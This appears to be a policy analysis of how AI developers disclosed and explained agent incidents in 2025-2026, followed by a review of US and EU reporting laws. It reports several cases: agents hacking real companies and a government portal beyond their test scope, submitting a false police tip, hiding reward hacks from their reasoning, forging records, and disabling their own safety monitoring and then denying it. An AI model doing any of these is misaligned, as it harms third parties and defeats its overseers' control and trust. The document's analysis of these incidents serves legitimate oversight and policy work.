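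Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reported on September 24 that the Australian government had made the breach public. Four days later, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized for both the access and its response. OpenAI now listed four agencies, while an earlier email had described one portal, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reported that the company later disclosed a sixth government site. On October 6, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized again before a parliamentary committee, where the company conceded that it had botched its handling of the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

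OpenAI's September account focuses on what happened, when the company knew, and what it would change. Together with the released documents, it makes the sequence of events unusually clear. An account of the deeper cause would have to explain why an agent that had been refused data at one agency then broke into another.

OpenAI's wish to finish its investigation first was a poor reason to wait, because the flaw was still there. Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability on September 15, so for about a month OpenAI had known about a flaw in a government server that the server's owner did not know about. Publishing immediately could have alerted attackers before anyone fixed the flaw, and the released messages show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. OpenAI could have avoided both the delay and the risks of publishing early by privately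 telling the right people in August.

### One faulty test, several developers

The best comparison between developers comes from tests by Irregular, which builds cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic began reviewing its old test records on July 23, two days after OpenAI's admission. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that it searched 141,006 test runs and had found three intrusions by July 24. It sent notices to Irregular and the three affected organizations on July 27. When it published its report on July 30, it had reached only two of the organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

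In each case, Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One model attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Another, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public library of Python code, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. The third model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

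Anthropic first described the incident as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It said Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the simulation. By August 31, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company was also blaming Claude's motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions. On September 9, Anthropic withdrew its original claim about Claude's beliefs and said it should not have relied solely on what Claude said it believed.

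Experiments had changed Anthropic's view. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and made it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more willing to acknowledge possible harm but behaved much the same, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In July, Anthropic had also been reassured that its newest model stopped once it realized its target was real, but in most reruns that model kept attacking. The company looked in training for the source of the biased reasoning but found no single root cause.

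Anthropic deserves credit for volunteering this correction, which made its models look worse. The correction also shows that a quick explanation can mislead. In July, Anthropic had listed four differences between its incidents and OpenAI's, including that operational failures explained its incidents and that its newest model had behaved well. Customers who read only the July post would have come away with a comparison too favorable to Anthropic.

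The September report added a fourth intrusion, from January. Anthropic's first search had missed a set of records, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. It signed an agreement giving METR eight weeks, with a possible extension, and access to records from outside the period when the incidents occurred. Those terms are much broader than the ones METR had at OpenAI.

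Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May during another Irregular test. An Irregular spokesperson said the same issue had affected several developers, all of whom were notified in late July (The Straits Times, *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026). Meta disclosed its own case in August. Google said nothing publicly until *The Wall Street Journal* reported the hacks on September 18, because it felt they did not require public disclosure (The Irish Times, *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies*, 2026). *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) noted that Google had been one of the few AI labs without a disclosed security lapse.

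Google then confirmed the intrusions and said it had made sure the three companies knew. Heather Adkins, a Google security executive, said Gemini had guessed credentials and used public information to enter websites it treated as within the scope of its test, and had stopped each time it identified the companies as real. Kerns (2026) concluded in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that the details pointed to human error.

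Anthropic had withdrawn nearly the same explanation nine days earlier, about tests by the same contractor. Google may be right about its own model, but Adkins cites no experiment to support the claim about what Gemini "thought," and Anthropic's experience is a good reason to want one. Google's account explains the immediate cause but leaves open whether Gemini would stop the next time.

### Form-filling agents and a list of 19 cases

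Most of the cases developers published in October were less dramatic. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, sorts them into four kinds: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting around a token or fee that protected data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact. It had briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved.

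An Anthropic model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," although it had none, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The police received the tip on July 18, according to Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). They learned where it came from on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

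Anthropic's four categories describe what Claude did but only partly explain why. The company withheld the organizations' names and some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems and partly because the organizations asked it to. A law requiring full public explanations would have to account for victims who do not want them.

By October 16, OpenAI had published a catalog of 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, Fortune reported that month. In September, Fortune (2026) had described one incident in which OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki and used it to swap tips on cheating in tests. The wiki clearly resembled the message board in the Hugging Face case, and such patterns are easier to see in a list than in a single report. But listing a case does not explain it. On October 20, OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had weakened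 its safety monitoring, and said that it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News.

### Delay in detecting and delay in telling

The table compares the main cases. It leaves out OpenAI's list because one row could not represent 19 different histories. Dates are in 2026 unless marked otherwise.

| Incident | Event | Detected | Affected party told | Public told | Found by | Cause given | Outside check | Later correction |
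|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, South Africa (xAI) | May 14, 2025 | Same day | Public event | May 15, 2025 | Users | Unauthorized prompt change | None known | None known |
| Grok, antisemitic posts (xAI) | July 8, 2025 | Same day | Public event | July 8, 2025; cause July 12 | Users and xAI | Old instructions restored by an update | None known | Replaced Musk's first explanation |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July 11 | July 19 | July 20 | July 21 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Security flaws, impossible tasks, training | METR, with limits | Motive revised in August |
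| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 | By September 24, by the government | OpenAI | Mainly events | Agency confirmed the flaw | More sites added |
| Three intrusions (Google) | May | Late July | Date not published | September 18 | Irregular, after Anthropic's review | Faulty test; model misjudged its scope | None known | None known |
| First three intrusions (Anthropic) | From April | July 24 | July 27; one not reached | July 30 | Anthropic | Faulty test; later, biased reasoning and recklessness | METR inquiry agreed | First explanation withdrawn |
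| Fourth intrusion (Anthropic) | January | August | By September 9 | September 9 | Anthropic | Faulty test; alignment analysis preliminary | METR inquiry agreed | None known |
| False police tip (Anthropic) | July 18 | Late September | October 7 | October 9 | Anthropic | Mainly events | None known | None known |

Except in the Grok case, most of the delay came before the developer knew about the incident. The Medicare breach took 54 days to detect and another 29 days to report to the agency. In Philadelphia, detection took about 70 of the 81 days before the police found out. Anthropic took months to discover its first three intrusions, then notified victims within three days and the public within six.

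Under a publication duty that starts at detection, the public might have learned about Google's intrusions up to seven weeks sooner, but the duty would have made little difference in Anthropic's cases. A duty to notify the victim, rather than the public, would have been enough to save the 29 days that Services Australia lost. Hoefer finds at least three different clocks in the Philadelphia case alone, and a law that sets one deadline for everything would not account for them.

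Publication can still speed up detection at other companies. OpenAI's July announcement prompted Anthropic's review, which uncovered the fault in Irregular's tests, and the warning then reached the other developers. Google might otherwise have learned of its intrusions much later, or never. But most of this benefit came from the announcement alone, since Anthropic began its review more than a month before OpenAI published its technical report.

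### Is voluntary practice improving?

The explanations have become more thorough. xAI's 2025 statements were a few paragraphs long. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published long technical reports and gave outside investigators some access, and Anthropic released the full record of its most worrying incident. Anthropic also said it was setting up a regular process with clear criteria for what it reports and when. Fischer and Presta count these reports and OpenAI's apology as signs of growing self-governance.

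But differences between xAI in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026 mostly reflect differences between the companies, so a fairer test is whether the same company did better the second time. xAI improved between May and July 2025, at least in the detail it gave. OpenAI was slower the second time. It told Hugging Face what had happened within a day of finding out, then took 29 days to tell Services Australia. The Hugging Face attack was more urgent because it was recent and involved stolen credentials, but OpenAI had just been through a major public incident when it decided to wait.

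Google's silence is stronger evidence against a general improvement. By September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all admitted to similar intrusions, so disclosure should have been less embarrassing than it was in July. Google also had an innocent-sounding cause to offer. According to the unraveling argument, a firm in this position will speak up, but Google said nothing until a newspaper had the story. So the best companies' reports have improved without producing a norm that all the large developers follow.

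### Do outsiders have to find the incident first?

Developers sometimes disclose incidents that nobody else was about to expose. Anthropic's July report is the clearest example. Neither of the victims Anthropic reached had detected the intrusions, and it could probably have kept quiet for a long time. It could probably have done the same with the false police tip, which it found itself and reported to the department. OpenAI also found the Medicare breach before the Australian government did, but told the agency late.

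A weaker criticism holds up better, which is that outsiders often prompted the search even when they did not find the incident themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI both began their large retrospective reviews after the Hugging Face attack, which Hugging Face had detected independently. Anthropic found its fourth intrusion only because it was preparing records for METR. Without this outside pressure, the companies might not have read their old transcripts.

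Outsiders also often decided when the public learned of an incident. A newspaper did so in Google's case, and the Australian government did in the Medicare case. In August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, disclosed that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorized actions during its tests (Cai, *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. This assessment, which helped explain the incident, came out on October 23, 80 days after the institute's first report and alongside its second.

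### The incidents nobody disclosed

The table can include only incidents that someone made public. If *The Wall Street Journal* had not learned about the Gemini incident, Google would have no row, and its record would look better than Anthropic's. Anthropic has the most rows partly because it searched so many transcripts and published what it found. Ranking developers by their number of known incidents would therefore favor the companies that search and disclose the least.

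The delays in the table are also biased, because the table leaves out incidents that were never published. If a developer detects ten incidents, publishes six after an average of 20 days, and never publishes the other four, a table like this one would show an average delay of 20 days. Voluntary disclosure is therefore probably working worse than the published cases suggest, and nobody outside the companies can tell how much worse.

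Even an honest developer may not know what its own search has missed. At the Australian hearing in October, Anthropic said that a review of its transcripts had found no unauthorized interactions with the country's government systems. That may well be right, but the company's first search in July had also seemed complete until staff found records it had missed. The rising number of published cases is also hard to interpret. Most of OpenAI's 19 cases happened before the Hugging Face attack but became public after it, so the surge in disclosures that autumn partly reflects companies searching harder.

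## Whether a developer can find the cause

A developer can explain a model's behavior only if it can find the cause. Google and Anthropic could not learn from their models' code why the models had attacked real companies, because nobody writes a model's behavior line by line.

Most of that behavior comes from training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual steps. In supervised fine-tuning, a developer takes a model that has learned to predict text and trains it on good example responses written by people or other models. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, reward signals score the model's responses and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. The signals cover things like accuracy, safety and whether users are pleased, and the developer decides how much each one counts. If the finished model behaves badly,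 the cause may be a faulty signal, a bad batch of examples, several changes that were harmless separately but caused problems together, or the instructions the model received at the time.

In four cases from 2025 and 2026, developers had very different success in telling these possibilities apart.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Google had the best evidence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. The mistake gave the model an incentive to leave its reward hacks out of that reasoning, which developers read to catch them.

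Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states that hacking-related terms became 61 percent less frequent over the course of training, while the features of solutions that tend to go with hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end. These figures come from a passage quoted on the forum LessWrong in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

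Suppose the model hacked 1,000 tasks at the start and 1,260 at the end, in line with the 26 percent rise. Its silent hacks would have risen from 112 to about 459, a fourfold increase, but anyone who searched the reasoning for telltale words would have seen a large apparent improvement.

Google also had a comparable run in which the penalty did not have access to the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is strong evidence that the penalty's access to the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning hacking in the other run. It does not explain why hacking itself increased, since a model can learn to hack in any run where hacking is rewarded. The evidence also comes from one small run that was not part of any production model.

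Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had already warned in March 2025, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, that this kind of pressure could teach models to hide their intentions. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic has made the same kind of mistake more than once, so Google's numbers are useful to other developers.

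A developer can try to fix this by hiding the reasoning from whatever assigns the penalty, but that may not always be enough. *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* found that a penalty on the output alone could still change the reasoning. The experiment trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on text puzzles, rewarding correct answers and, in one version, subtracting points each time a certain word appeared in the final output. The reasoning may change because reasoning that avoids the word tends to lead to an output that avoids it, so training reinforces both. Google's comparison run showed little sign of this effect, but another developer's run might show it.

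Google had an advantage that incident investigators often lack. It knew what mistake it had made and only had to measure the effect.

### The goblins

OpenAI had to work backward from a strange behavior to its cause. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a training reward. The goblins were mostly harmless, but investigating a serious incident would require several of the same steps.

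OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the model's launch, and "gremlin" by 52 percent. The company was not especially alarmed. After a bigger increase with GPT-5.4, it looked again and found that ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of "goblin" mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

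This did not yet show that training was the cause, because the Nerdy personality's instructions to be playful and enjoy the world's strangeness might have been enough to bring out the goblins. OpenAI therefore used its coding agent, Codex, to compare responses from training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that did not. In 76.2 percent of the datasets, the reward for sounding nerdy tended to give higher scores to the responses with creature words. Comparing responses to the same task helped rule out the possibility that some tasks led to both creature words and high scores for unrelated reasons.

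OpenAI still had to explain why the model mentioned goblins to people who had never chosen Nerdy. It tracked these mentions during training and found that they grew by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop. Training rewarded playful responses, some of which mentioned goblins, so the model mentioned them more often. OpenAI then used some of the model's responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which strengthened the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Further investigation added raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons to the list, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

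In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and mentions of goblins became less common in GPT-5.4. OpenAI also removed the reward that favored them and filtered its training data. Mentions increased again in GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy personality. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so it did not get all of the fixes. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that suppresses the mentions but does not remove the model's tendency to make them. It also published a command that removes the instruction for anyone who wants the goblins back.

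Neither the fall in goblin mentions nor the later rise is a good test of OpenAI's theory. Retiring Nerdy removed the playful instructions along with the responses that contained most of the goblins, so mentions would have fallen even if the reward had nothing to do with them. The theory predicts the rise in GPT-5.5, but other causes could also have produced it. A direct test would train two copies of a model, one with the suspect reward and one without, and compare how often each mentions goblins. OpenAI's post reports no such test. It gives good evidence that the reward contributed, but calling the reward the "root cause" also implies that removing it prevents a repeat, which the post has not yet shown.

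### GPT-4o's flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and it began to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI publicly explained GPT‑4o's sycophancy twice. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said only that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Willison (2025) called this explanation "relatively thin."

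The second post, on May 2, was much more specific. The update had combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It added that the model's memory of a user sometimes made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence that it did so in general.

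A developer who read only the first post might have decided to collect longer-term feedback. The second post, which did not retract the first, gave developers a reason to check whether a new reward weakens the effect of an old one. Willison compared the second post to a good postmortem of a service outage.

The evidence is weaker than for the goblins, though. OpenAI called its conclusions an "early assessment," wrote that each change "may have played a part," and gave no measurements of any change's effect. Withdrawing the update brought back a more balanced model, which shows that something in the update caused the problem but doesn't identify which change or changes were responsible. To separate the effects of three changes that might interact, a developer would have to train eight versions of the model, one for each combination. With ten changes, it would need 1,024. OpenAI's earlier tests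 of the individual changes helped little, because each change had looked beneficial alone and none of the tests before launch specifically tracked flattery.

OpenAI had stronger support for its explanation of how the update got past its own review. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the standard tests and a small trial with users looked good, so the company launched it. OpenAI called this "the wrong call." It didn't need an experiment to establish this, because the people involved already knew what had happened. Outsiders can also check some of what a company does next. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) set out to do this by comparing public statements with observed actions.

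A company that cannot yet explain what happened in training can therefore still explain its own decisions, as OpenAI did within about a week. Its later account of the Hugging Face attack gave the least detail about why staff dismissed the early warnings, and the difficulty of the science does not excuse that gap.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

OpenAI made the least progress on the two October cases for which it had no satisfying explanation. One of the agents that had weakened its safety monitoring then denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Zorz (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* that the tasks were routine coding work. The agents had taken ordinary instructions as permission. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence.

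These cases are harder to explain than the goblins because two events are too few to compare rates between settings or versions of a model, and there is no single word to search for. The possible explanations also predict nearly the same actions. An agent could switch off a monitor because it is over-persistent and the monitor is in its way, or because it wants to escape oversight.

To help separate the two, researchers could give agents the same task and obstruct it with either a safety monitor or a harmless program that slows the work equally. If the agents remove both equally often, over-persistence becomes a more likely explanation. If they mostly remove the monitor, OpenAI has a more serious problem. The false denial would need a separate experiment, because an agent can misreport its work by summarizing carelessly or by trying to hide something.

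The disclosure was useful even though it did not identify a cause. Any company that runs coding agents can check whether its agents can change their own monitoring, and remove that ability, before anyone knows why an agent would use it.

### Testing a suspected cause

Investigators start with records of the agent's instructions, actions and written reasoning, along with the model's version and training history. Keeping these records takes storage and staff time, and customers may object to developers keeping their conversations. But gaps in the records can lead investigators to overlook an incident, as happened when Anthropic's first search missed an intrusion.

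Even complete records may leave out the motive. At the very start of the run, Google's model left about one in nine of its hacks out of its written reasoning, so an investigator who read all of it could still have missed those. This problem will probably get worse. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Models that are better at predicting text perform better without written reasoning, and reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase models' control over what they write in it. The paper calls its measures of both abilities imperfect. Developers may not know how much control a model has. In October 2026, Cheng wrote that Gemini 3.1 Pro still had more control than any current model, and that nobody had noticed at its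 release because the relevant test did not exist.

Rerunning the model can correct a mistaken reading of the records. If researchers put it back in the same situation and change one detail at a time, they can learn what triggers the behavior. This is how Anthropic discovered that its first account of Claude's beliefs was wrong. Rerunning requires the developer to keep a working copy of the model, rebuild the setting, and let investigators use both. OpenAI did not give METR this access. Rare behavior takes many runs to reproduce. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 runs on average, a researcher who runs it 1,000 times has a 37 percent chance of never seeing the behavior. About 3,000 runs give a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

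Reruns can reveal a trigger but not how the model acquired the tendency. To learn that, the developer has to search its training data and rewards for anything that encouraged the behavior. This was fairly easy with goblins, but no keyword would find every example of an agent treating a vague instruction as permission. The developer would have to describe the pattern, use an AI classifier to look for it in a huge number of records, and check a sample by hand.

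Finding training data that matches a behavior doesn't prove that the data caused it, either. According to OpenAI, later training data included the model's own responses that mentioned goblins, so the goblins found there were partly a result of the model's habit of mentioning them. A bad example may also have had no effect, because the model saw far more good ones.

The most convincing test is to retrain the model without the suspected cause and keep everything else the same. Google's comparison comes closest to this. Retraining a flagship model from scratch would take enormous computing power, and one repeat might not be enough because chance affects each run's outcome. Developers can save money by repeating only the last stages or by using a small model, as the Qwen experiment did. But a small model may lack the skills that made the large one dangerous. For example, developers would learn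 little about why a large model broke out of a test environment by testing a small one that lacks the ability to do so.

Retraining can also wrongly rule out a cause. Suppose two rewards each encourage an agent to ignore restrictions, and either one is enough to produce the behavior. The agent would still ignore restrictions if it were retrained without one of them, so a researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

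Finally, the developer has to check that its fix works, using tests that played no part in designing it. Redwood Research warns that selecting against the reward hacking developers have observed may push a model toward hacks they are less likely to catch. A developer could mistake this for success, as the encouraging drop in hacking-related words in Google's run illustrates. The scale of use also matters. A developer that sees no failures in 3,000 suitable tests can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. But even below that rate, a model that handles a million similar tasks a day could fail hundreds of times daily.

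### Would a mandate produce false explanations?

Finding the cause can take a long time. OpenAI published the cause of the goblins more than five months after it first measured them, even though the behavior was common and easy to count. If a law required developers to give the cause of every incident within 30 days, they would often have to guess.

Critics of a mandate can argue that companies would present guesses as findings. A company facing a deadline has an incentive to report a definite cause that it has already fixed rather than admit that it doesn't know the cause, and few outsiders would have the evidence to contradict it. A confident but false explanation may be worse than none, because other developers might copy the wrong fix and the company might stop looking for the real cause.

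Companies already give premature explanations without a mandate. OpenAI was too confident about why its agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic initially blamed its intrusions mainly on an operational failure. These cases suggest that public pressure is enough to make companies answer too early, so keeping disclosure voluntary doesn't solve the problem. A legal deadline could still make it worse by penalizing companies that have no answer.

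The best reply is that the law could require a developer to state how confident it is in its explanation, to write "cause unknown" when that is true, and to publish dated corrections. This would answer much of the objection, but each requirement needs some care.

Phrases like "may have played a part" are not very informative statements of confidence. It would be better to require developers to say whether they only noticed that two things occurred together, reproduced the behavior, or removed the suspected ingredient and saw the behavior stop. Readers could then judge the claim by the evidence rather than by the company's tone.

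A rule for "cause unknown" is harder to get right, because a company with something to hide would also give that answer. Accepting those two words alone would officially allow firms that know the cause to pass for firms that don't, as in Dye's model. The developer should also have to list the explanations it considered, the tests it ran, the records it lacks and the date of its next update. This adds little work for a company that has investigated. A company could still choose weak tests, so the value of the list depends partly on who investigates.

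A developer that corrects an explanation should leave the original statement visible and explain what new evidence changed it. It should also correct every document that repeats the error, which OpenAI did not do when it corrected its account of its agents' motive in August. The duty to correct has to continue after the news coverage ends, because some of the best evidence comes late. For example, a rule that required nothing more after Anthropic's July report would have left the wrong explanation uncorrected.

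## What AI laws in the United States and Europe require

No AI law covering the largest developers in the United States and the European Union requires them to publish the cause of a behavioral incident. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers to send a state agency a short report, but only for a narrow class of events. In the EU, developers that signed its Code of Practice have agreed to give regulators a root-cause analysis of each serious incident, but the public has no right to read it. The US federal government has so far issued a set of voluntary practices and a demand with no stated penalty.

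### California's short report

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers developers of "frontier" models, which are those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The strictest duties and all the fines apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

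These developers have to report any "critical safety incident." The law recognizes four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk."

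A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control.

According to Brookings, the developer must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent public threat. Under the statutory text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, the report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

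If the Hugging Face break-in qualified, OpenAI could have met these requirements in three sentences: "Between July 11 and 13, 2026, AI agents taking a test left their test environment and broke into another company's servers. The incident qualifies because the agents deceived us to get around our controls, in a way that demonstrates increased catastrophic risk. It involved internal use of a frontier model." Such a report would leave out the impossible tasks, the reward hacking in training, and the staff who saw the message board in May. A developer can give "the reasons the incident qualifies" by explaining why an event counts as deception, without explaining why the model deceived anyone.

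The public would not see even those three sentences. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, although the state may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymized, aggregated annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. If the state receives only a handful of reports a year, a summary that protects the developers' identities can't contain much that other developers could use.

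A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, which only the state attorney general can seek. A damaging disclosure could cost a company the size of OpenAI or Google much more.

### New York and Illinois

Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) points out that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same words as California's law, and that the state laws require incident reports to include little more than the date and a brief summary. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by the think tank American Enterprise Institute, treats the three laws as variations on one model that combines transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

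New York's version has a shorter reporting deadline and higher penalties. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state will get information sooner, but the shorter deadline won't widen the range of incidents developers must report or make the reports more informative.

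Some state laws also make it harder to share companies' assessments of their internal AI use, by restricting what states can do with them. Arnold and Llerena find this confusing, because the assessments may reveal dangers that only the federal government has the expertise to handle. They use an Illinois state agency as an example of where such information could be "locked away."

### What developers do have to publish

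The documents California requires AI developers to publish are mostly plans and assessments made before anything goes wrong. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, and a transparency report for each new frontier model. Every three months, they must also give the Office of Emergency Services a confidential assessment of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

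SB 53 also affects incident explanations indirectly, by prohibiting developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. The rule gives developers some legal obligation to be honest in the explanations they volunteer. Anthropic's withdrawn explanation of its models' intrusions would probably be exempt, because the company believed it at the time and later corrected it. But the rule applies only to what a developer chooses to say, so a company that is unsure of the cause can avoid any risk of violating it by publishing nothing.

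The law also penalizes large developers that don't follow their own published frameworks. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for "loss of control" dangers, but had not done so for its latest models. A developer that promised in its framework to publish the root cause of every serious incident could therefore be penalized in California for breaking that promise, which gives developers a reason not to make it.

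### Did the Hugging Face break-in meet the state threshold?

The break-in did not kill or injure anyone or cause a catastrophe, so it was not one of the first three kinds of critical safety incident. That leaves only the fourth, which has several elements. In July, when much less was known about the attack, Arnold and Llerena found that the break-in might satisfy some of these elements, but that it was far from clear whether it satisfied all of them.

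They thought the agents might have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI, but might also have just used every available means to solve the task. Public reports at the time did not reveal whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's August study strengthened the case for deception because it found that agents had forged records.

However, this provision applies only if the model uses deception *to subvert* the developer's controls or monitoring. The agents escaped their sandboxes by exploiting software flaws, which is closer to breaking in than to deceiving anyone. They mostly aimed their deception at an automated scorer that they expected to read their transcripts. That scorer might count as monitoring, but OpenAI's version of the test did not have one. A court would therefore have to decide whether a model can "subvert" monitoring that it expects but that does not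 exist.

The exception for tests is less of an obstacle. ExploitGym measures hacking skill rather than deception, and Arnold and Llerena knew of no sign that anyone had planned for an attack on a real company. OpenAI would have had trouble arguing that it was testing for this behavior.

Arnold and Llerena considered the final element, materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to satisfy, because the attack did limited financial damage, hurt nobody, and fell far short of the mass casualties or destruction that the law describes. The argument that the attack met this element is stronger than these facts suggest, because SB 53 lists autonomous cyberattacks and evasion of a developer's control among the routes to catastrophe, and the Hugging Face attack involved both. The fourth category also doesn't require harm to have occurred. But the law sets no baseline for measuring an increase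 in risk, so OpenAI could have argued that the attack only revealed abilities it already knew its models had.

A careful lawyer could therefore have advised OpenAI that it had no duty to report. The prevailing view in California was that the state's law, SB 53, did not apply. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake. OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law after the incident, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

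Earlier bills would have covered more incidents. SB 1047, a previous Wiener bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, included cases where a model acted autonomously in ways no user had requested, if the incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The RAISE Act had a similar clause when New York's legislature first passed it. Neither bill required deception, so the only serious dispute over the Hugging Face attack would have been whether it increased the risk of critical harm.

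The deception element better fits a much smaller incident, in which an OpenAI coding agent weakened its own safety monitoring and then denied it. The agent deceived its developer about the developer's own monitoring, and this happened outside any test. OpenAI could still argue that the denial came afterward and was not the means of weakening the monitor, or that a coding agent with its monitor switched off is far from causing 50 deaths.

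The deeper problem is that a developer must investigate an incident before it can tell whether the incident involved deception or what it implies about future risk. Arnold and Llerena object that incident reporting is supposed to produce this information, so a law should not make reporting depend on already having it. The 15-day reporting period starts when the developer *discovers* a critical safety incident, and a company that never looks closely enough at why its agents act as they do may never discover one. Polinsky and Shavell's warning that disclosure duties can discourage investigation applies here.

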